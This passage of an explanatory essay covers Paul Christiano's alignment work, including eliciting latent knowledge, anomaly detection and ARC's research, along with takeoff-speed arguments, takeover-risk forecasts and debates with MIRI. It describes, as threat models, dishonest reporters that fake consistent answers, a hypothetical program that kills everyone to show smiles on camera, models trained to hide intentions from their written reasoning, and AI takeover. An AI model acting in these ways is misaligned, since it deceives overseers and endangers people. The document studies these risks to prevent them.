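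The translator also has a speed advantage, because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. This advantage may disappear too as the predictor grows. If the predictor's model has ten trillion variables, a single lookup could involve a great many of them, while imitating a person's reasoning might take no more computation than before. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that a cleverly chosen set of difficult questions would restore the translator's advantage.

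Consistency checks use relationships that people understand even when they can't label the individual facts. Christiano's example was that a bark usually means there is a dog, so a reporter's answers about barks and dogs should agree. People could also compare two nearly identical break-ins, one with obvious tampering and one without, and become suspicious if the reporter mentioned tampering only in the first. A dishonest reporter could still pass by telling a consistent story. The checks depend mostly on what humans know, so if the predictor is large, faking consistency might be easier than translating what the predictor knows.

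Christiano had therefore put most of his effort into asking *why* the answers were consistent. In an extreme case, a single weight in the network links barks to dogs, which is a very simple explanation. A complicated coincidence in the inputs would be a worse one. An objective could reward explanations that are simple or that depend on few facts about the input or the network. Christiano told Filan that none of the versions he had tried quite worked.

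He hoped that separating knowledge from goals would also help with high-stakes decisions. A manual containing what a scheming AI knows might be smaller than the AI, and so easier for gradient descent to find. If that failed or wasn't enough, he expected to need more ordinary measures. Developers could search for inputs that make an AI propose something catastrophic, without carrying out the proposal, and train it not to. Changing the activity of the AI's neurons directly could make the search easier, but developers might not know what situation the altered neurons represented, or whether the proposed action would be bad in it.

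### The research loop

The atoms example came from a method Christiano used constantly. He began with a story in which an AI kills everyone despite the best existing techniques, and stripped it down to the simplest conditions that still lead to disaster. Then he tried to design an algorithm for that story alone. If he succeeded, he tried to combine the algorithm with his solutions to earlier stories, a step he considered mostly a formality at that stage. Then he looked for a story the new algorithm couldn't handle.

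A typical story includes a few lines of code that a network might have learned, a description of the world, and an assumption about training, for example that gradient descent finds the simplest program with a given score. In one story, the code tries out actions until it finds one that leads to smiling faces on camera, and the easiest way to get them is to kill everyone and put smiles in front of the lens. Christiano would like gradient descent to find a program that reports what it knows instead, including the fact that the humans are dead. He then has to find an objective that would produce this program.

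Christiano had already described his approach in *My research methodology* in March 2021. The ELK report presents it as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. The strategy loses if the case is possible, even if it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little time to invent others. Working on paper also lets them reject many ideas in the time it would take to test one on a real network.

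The game shows which strategies lack a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often a real network would become a human simulator. A strategy that loses the game might still work on every system anyone builds. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that honest answers to easy questions might carry over to hard ones in practice, but it seeks a strategy that doesn't depend on this.

Christiano prefers to let the bigger theoretical questions arise from such problems. Filan asked him about researchers who start by asking what optimization is or what it means to be an agent. Christiano replied that he would rather work on an algorithm until it clearly needs an answer to a question like that, because by then he knows what the answer has to do.

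### The deadline at the end of 2022

Christiano told Filan that if the theory was making no progress, he would "pretty much know" by the end of 2022 and could wind it down. He hoped for big wins well before then. In the ELK report, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works in every case, and a 25% chance of enough progress within a year to change the overall picture.

The Alignment Research Center offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposing strategies to solve the problem. In one early round it assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. According to Longterm Wiki, the center ultimately received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes.

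At the end of 2022 ARC was continuing its theoretical work in a new direction, with ELK still unsolved. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November of that year, develops the idea of asking why something holds. Researchers would first explain why the diamond appears on camera in ordinary cases, namely because it is in the vault. If a new plan also led to a picture of the diamond but this explanation did not account for it, they would treat the plan as suspect. They would not need to translate the AI's whole model into human terms. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, explained the approach to Filan on AXRP in 2023.

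Anomaly detection of this kind needs an exact account of what an explanation is. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which ARC also released in 2022, starts from the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, treating die rolls as independent puts the chance of twenty sixes in a row at (1/6)²⁰, or about one in 3.7 quadrillion. Someone who discovers that the die is loaded can correct the estimate. A person who only rolled dice and counted results would almost certainly never see such a run.

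ARC has since made this comparison its main test. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, sets out the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that estimates based on a system's structure can be at least as good as estimates from running it on random inputs. Such a method could matter for disasters too rare to appear in testing, like the one Christiano described to Filan, which would occur once in a quadrillion decisions.

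In *Competing with sampling*, a researcher who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022 describes its progress in 2025 as the fastest since then, and credits most of it to this more concrete goal. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* presents methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, including counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for neural networks with random weights. These results are still some way from the original problem, because ELK is about finding out what a network has learned in training, and a network with random weights has learned nothing.

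One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious version, aimed at improving the assumptions researchers make when they analyze a model. Someone replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda so far. Christiano has kept the ambitious version. In *Returning to ARC*, published in 2026 when he came back to run the organization, he describes two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, which he thinks is less likely than not.

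He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months. He gave Filan a similar deadline, which passed without a clear verdict because ARC could replace a failed approach with a new one. ARC could do so again, but the goal is now easier to check. Researchers can measure whether a method beats sampling for the same computation, while in 2021 progress meant that nobody had yet thought of a counterexample.

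## Takeoff speed, forecasts and disagreements

Whether alignment research finishes in time depends on how long takeoff lasts, the period in which AI goes from speeding up human work to making it obsolete. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years, counting from when AI has doubled what people get done. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it takes only a month. Most people would find even five years absurdly fast, but Christiano's estimate was on the slow side among people who worried about alignment.

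### The case against a takeoff of weeks

In the fastest takeoff scenarios, known as "foom", AI systems inside a laboratory get good at improving AI before they are much use for biology, factories or drones. They go through many generations of improvement while the outside world notices little, and emerge capable enough to take over within a month or less. Christiano agreed that AI systems would eventually drive most AI progress, but he disputed the numbers behind these scenarios.

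Suppose that AI productivity doubles every year while humans do the research. When AI systems match the human researchers, they add a second workforce of about the same size. Research then goes roughly twice as fast, so the next doubling takes about six months to a year, and later doublings are shorter. In the most favorable case for foom, research speeds up in exact proportion to the workforce and never gets harder. The first doubling then takes about five months, the next about three and the one after that less than two, and growth becomes explosive within a year. Christiano expected it to be slower, because researchers use up the easy improvements. Still, the last stages would take only weeks, and he admitted that what he had in mind "may feel a lot like foom".

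Christiano differed more clearly on where takeoff would happen. He expected systems that match people at AI research to also match them at many other jobs, so AI would already be one of the world's most important industries and would have had impressive applications for a year or more. Filan asked whether many groups would then have technology nearly as good as the leader's. Christiano thought so, but said there might be only a few because large training runs favor large firms. He imagined a $500 billion project at Google that was mostly automating Google while the whole world watched. This didn't make him much less afraid. The main benefit he saw was that AI systems would by then make up a large part of the AI industry, and some of them could work on alignment.

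The argument assumes that investors and companies anticipate AI's value and act on it. In a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky objected that even financial markets had reacted late and violently to trouble in mortgages. He saw no reason to expect AI's effect on the economy, which isn't an asset market, to arrive earlier and more smoothly.

### Two curves

One of Christiano's two reasons for expecting takeoff to take years rather than decades is a feedback loop. The cost of getting the same work out of an AI halves roughly every year, but this has little effect while AI does little of the work. For instance, doubling the number of neural networks that can drive cars barely raises total output. Once AI systems can stand in for researchers, doubling their number is more like doubling the number of people, and some of their work goes into improving AI.

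The other reason applies even without the loop. If people and AI systems are interchangeable, total output is the sum of a slowly growing curve and a fast one. Say that human output is 100 and grows 3% a year, while AI output is 12.5 and doubles every year:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 113 |
| 3 | 109 | 100 | 209 |
| 6 | 119 | 800 | 919 |

The total rises only from about 93 to 113 in the three years before year 0, then grows eightfold over the next six years, although AI doubles at the same rate throughout.

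Christiano called the assumption of interchangeable workers "very unrealistic". If AI projects need some human work that nobody can automate, the shortage of humans will limit how much gets done. The pace of AI progress can also change, since it depends on how much people invest in research. He thought the basic shape of the curve would stay the same despite these complications, but described himself as more of a hobbyist than an expert on these questions.

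Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The example above meets this definition, because the total grows from 113 to 313 in the first four years and never quite doubles in one year. A "slow" takeoff can therefore change the economy beyond recognition within six years. The 2018 post mostly responds to other people's arguments for a sudden jump. In the interview, Christiano also argues directly for a slow takeoff, based on the rate at which AI improves.

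Filan pointed out that the ordinary economy has a feedback loop too. Richer societies have supported more people, who have had more ideas, yet nobody expects output to start doubling every few years. Christiano answered that growth had sped up enormously over the long run. Output once took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 years to double and now takes about 20. He gave two reasons why the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century. First, people now have as many children as they want rather than as many as they can feed, so extra output no longer produces extra people. Second, change already takes about as long as raising a new generation, and it may be hard for a human society to change much faster. Neither limit would apply to AI systems, so AI could make growth accelerate again.

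### Does intelligence have a simple secret?

Filan suggested that someone might discover the ideal equation for reasoning well with limited time and computing power, and that AI would then leap ahead overnight. Christiano said he had no deep insight into whether intelligence has a simple core, and that none of the proposed candidates had persuaded him. He relied instead on the record of other fields, where many people who spend billions of dollars on a problem rarely overlook something small that makes a huge difference. He said an idea that helped as much as a computer ten times the size would be an exceptional find. He thought big surprises were more likely in machine learning than in aircraft design, but still rare.

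His own figures make this less reassuring. At one doubling a year, a tenfold gain equals more than three years of ordinary progress, so a single exceptional discovery at the wrong moment could account for most of the progress in a takeoff that he expected to last one to five years.

Christiano said he would move closer to the foom view if small groups periodically made big gains because they were lucky or unusually clever. He expected small, predictable gains from large efforts. He thought sudden leaps, such as DeepMind's in Go, had probably followed sudden increases in investment. He attributed more than half, perhaps two thirds, of the recent progress he could notice to bigger training runs. He expected this growth to slow well before AI took over most work, since neither budgets nor the number of researchers could keep multiplying. But he acknowledged that the research effort might grow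 even faster if transformative AI came soon.

So far the scale-up has continued. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That growth comes partly from buying more chips, so it can't be used to check Christiano's figure for falling costs. The results that alarmed him in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits his expectation that large, well-funded firms would lead.

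Christiano's disagreement with Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought many people into the field, was also about who would hold power. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one firm or country would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the firm or country could crush anyone who objected to its decisions. Christiano was already skeptical while Bostrom was writing the book. He considered outcomes with many powerful actors the great majority, and found it odd that they got a single chapter. Bostrom had wondered whether to cut that chapter. Filan, who had reread much of the book, replied that Bostrom often warned readers not to judge a scenario's likelihood by the space he gave it.

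Five years later, people still disagree about takeoff speed, but by less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think even a 20% chance is high enough to require a plan. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano's short-term worry is now that AI development is automating itself and that this will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of labor going into AI research. This process is central to the foom story, though it is happening at widely watched companies.

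### Christiano's numbers, then and now

In April 2023, between his interviews with Filan and Patel, Christiano posted a list of guesses about "doom", which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns into charts. He warned that the guesses had about half a significant figure of precision, and that he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% depending on the day. The main estimates from 2021 to 2026 measure quite different things:

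| Date | What the figure measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI makes most human work much faster, within 10, 20 and 40 years | 5–10%, about 25%, about 50% | Filan |
| 2021 | Expected loss of humanity's potential from failing to align AI | 10–20% | Filan |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans built, rather than by AI that other AI built | 15% | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
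| October 2023 | "Timelines", in the summary of the interview | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Patel |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | about 10% | Patel |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if development does not slow | about 1 in 3 | Patel |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | about 1 in 2 | Wells |

The 2021 loss of 10–20% is the chance of failure multiplied by how bad failure would be, so it is not a probability of takeover. If failure destroys nearly everything of value, the figure implies a 10–20% chance of failure, but if failure destroys half, it implies 20–40%. Early in the interview, Christiano put the loss from the worst possible alignment failure at close to 100%, but near the end he guessed that an AI takeover might be half as good as humans deciding what happens in space. The 22% from 2023 is consistent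 with either reading.

The April 2023 list also gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time. The 46% includes mistakes people might make with AI systems that obey them. Takeover accounts for slightly less than half of the danger. Christiano had similarly told Filan that alignment was about half of the risk in the transition to AI.

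Of the two one-year figures from 2026, the one in three applies if nothing slows development, while the 10% allows for the chance that something does. Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover at full speed would be "significantly more" than 10%. Dividing the 10% by the one in three would therefore not give the chance that superintelligence, once built, takes over. Wells reports that Christiano, in his lectures, called the risk "exceptionally high" even if governments intervene.

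Christiano's forecasts are easier to compare on timing. In 2021 he gave at most a 10% chance that AI would be making most human work much faster by 2031. By November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that, on the current course, AI able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Such an AI could presumably also speed up most work. The October 2023 figures lie in between, but they are only a rough guide because the summary includes no milestone.

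His view of how dangerous AI would be if nobody took care seems to have changed much less. In a 2023 reply to readers, he put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans built at around 50% if there were no effort to prevent it. His 2026 estimate of a coin flip is similar but has a three-year limit. The two estimates are only roughly comparable, because moving as fast as possible is not quite the same as making no effort, but they suggest that he mainly changed his mind about the timing.

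*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited as evidence the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and findings by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. Other forecasters had also been too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that experts had expected less progress than occurred, and that the general public and people with excellent forecasting records had done worse. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano still stresses how uncertain the timing is.

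The risk of theft, one detail of the 2021 takeoff story, has also become more urgent. Christiano told Filan that spies would try to steal advanced AI but would generally be fairly far behind. He now says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" have recently had enough access inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Constantin reports that Christiano wants both companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he expects to take months and possibly a year.

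### How bad would an AI takeover be?

Christiano's "half as good" is on a scale where a universe that stays barren is zero and a future in which humans choose what happens in space is one. He told Filan that the value was close enough to zero to make alignment worth working on, and close enough to one that he definitely didn't want humanity to go extinct and leave nothing behind. If someone convinced him it was much higher, he would at some point switch to other risks from AI. He listed this among his most important uncertainties and thought it was the least likely of them to be resolved.

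A future that AI controls could have some value if the AI systems themselves matter morally. In October 2023, Christiano told Patel there was a significant chance that people would eventually build systems it would be seriously wrong to mistreat, and he didn't dismiss the possibility even for systems that already existed. He said companies should not build such systems in large numbers to make money.

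Christiano did not conclude that humanity should hand over the future to AI. He thought even a hundred years was too short for people to decide on successors, a choice they would naturally work out over several generations. Because AI development may take only years, he wanted to build AI that leaves the decision open. He argued that nobody should build a technology if the only way to cope with it is to be ready to hand the world over to it. He also did not want an AI company to choose humanity's successors on everyone's behalf.

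### The disagreement with MIRI

Christiano told Filan that his views fall between two camps, one of which, MIRI, is far more pessimistic than he is. He gave about even odds that researchers could find an algorithm that does roughly what deep learning does, just as well, without trying to kill anyone. MIRI doubted that anyone could align a system resembling current deep learning at all. By his account, MIRI would rather find one task that such a system can do safely, at great expense, and use the result to make the world safe or to buy time for a different kind of AI.

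Christiano's plan depends on keeping what an AI knows while discarding its goals. As he explained it, MIRI thinks a mind becomes capable by pursuing a goal, so it may make no sense to speak of the capability apart from the goal. The same objection applies to conventional researchers who ask why anyone would build an agent when they could build a tool that explains the world. Christiano thought the separation could fail in several ways, and he was mostly working on ways other than the one MIRI emphasized.

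MIRI also doubts that a good algorithm would help much, because big projects usually fail at the first attempt and a company in a hurry would pick something easier that destroys the world. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that even finding a strategy with a significant chance that anyone survives is too difficult. He doesn't think it impossible in principle, and imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. If MIRI is right about first attempts, humanity won't get to write that textbook by trial and error. Christiano disputes the premise that everything must work the first time, because he expects misaligned systems to fail in smaller ways beforehand.

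The two sides also start their research differently. Many at MIRI favor agent foundations, the study of basic questions such as what an agent is and how it should make decisions, hoping that clear answers will make alignment easier. Christiano takes up such questions only when an algorithm needs them. Even then he just reads what others have written, because that takes little effort, and goes back to the algorithm. He worries about starting with the questions because there may be no complete theory to find.

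Christiano didn't call open-ended study crazy, and he guessed that it might suit fields in which people go out and observe nature. His experience is in computer science, where he thinks starting from a problem generally works well. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether MIRI is right that an intelligent system's knowledge and goals can't be separated. If it is, Christiano's kind of research would be looking for an algorithm that doesn't exist, and a failed attempt wouldn't show that no such algorithm exists.

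### The disagreement with laboratory researchers

Other researchers, many of them at AI companies, were less worried than Christiano and would be surprised if a system trained with current methods tried to kill anyone. Some thought the problem wasn't very hard and the greatest danger was getting the basics wrong. Others thought nobody yet knew what would be hard, so the priority was to collect good data early and adapt to it. They expected Christiano's theoretical work to make no progress for years until he gave up, which he said MIRI expected too.

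The main factual disagreement between Christiano and the optimists was about how alien AI reasoning will be. The optimists expected AI systems to think quickly but in ways that people can follow, so that a person could judge fairly well what a proposed action would do. Christiano agreed that very fast, understandable thinking would be extremely powerful, and said he believed this more than most people do. But he worked on the cases where people can't follow the reasoning, which the optimists hoped would not matter much.

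Christiano conceded it was "fairly plausible" that existing methods would be enough if a competent team that cared about alignment applied them well. The methods might also only need to work until AI systems could take over alignment research. He said that if he became convinced of this, he would probably stop inventing algorithms and help companies apply what was already known.

*Success without dignity*, an essay that draws heavily on conversations with Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, develops this hope. It divides the task into first aligning roughly human-level AI, then containing any misaligned AI while keeping systems aligned as they grow more capable. The essay argues that once people have aligned roughly human-level AI, the world will have changed so much that almost any outcome is possible. If so, people would not need a complete solution at the start, only methods good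 enough to produce trustworthy helpers.

Current systems mostly seem nice, which gives the optimists some support. Patel reports that one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and Erdil was over how much this reveals about systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people. OpenAI's experiments also showed that training can teach a model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, which is a practical obstacle to the hope that reasoning will stay understandable. Experts in the field still disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the standard picture of an AI takeover than its interviewer had expected.

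According to Patel, by November 2026 Christiano thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The even odds he gave in 2021 were for whether researchers could find a good algorithm, so his later view isn't simply a more pessimistic answer to the same question. His recent 10% estimate for ARC differs from both because it also requires ARC to finish in time.

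The plan he described to Patel is for AI systems to work out the rest of the solution during the intelligence explosion. He had expected something like this in 2021, when he told Filan that AI systems would do almost all alignment work before the end. He thought then that they would probably have between one and five years to do it. If superintelligence is less than a year away, they may have only months, and people would have to judge very quickly whether to trust the results.
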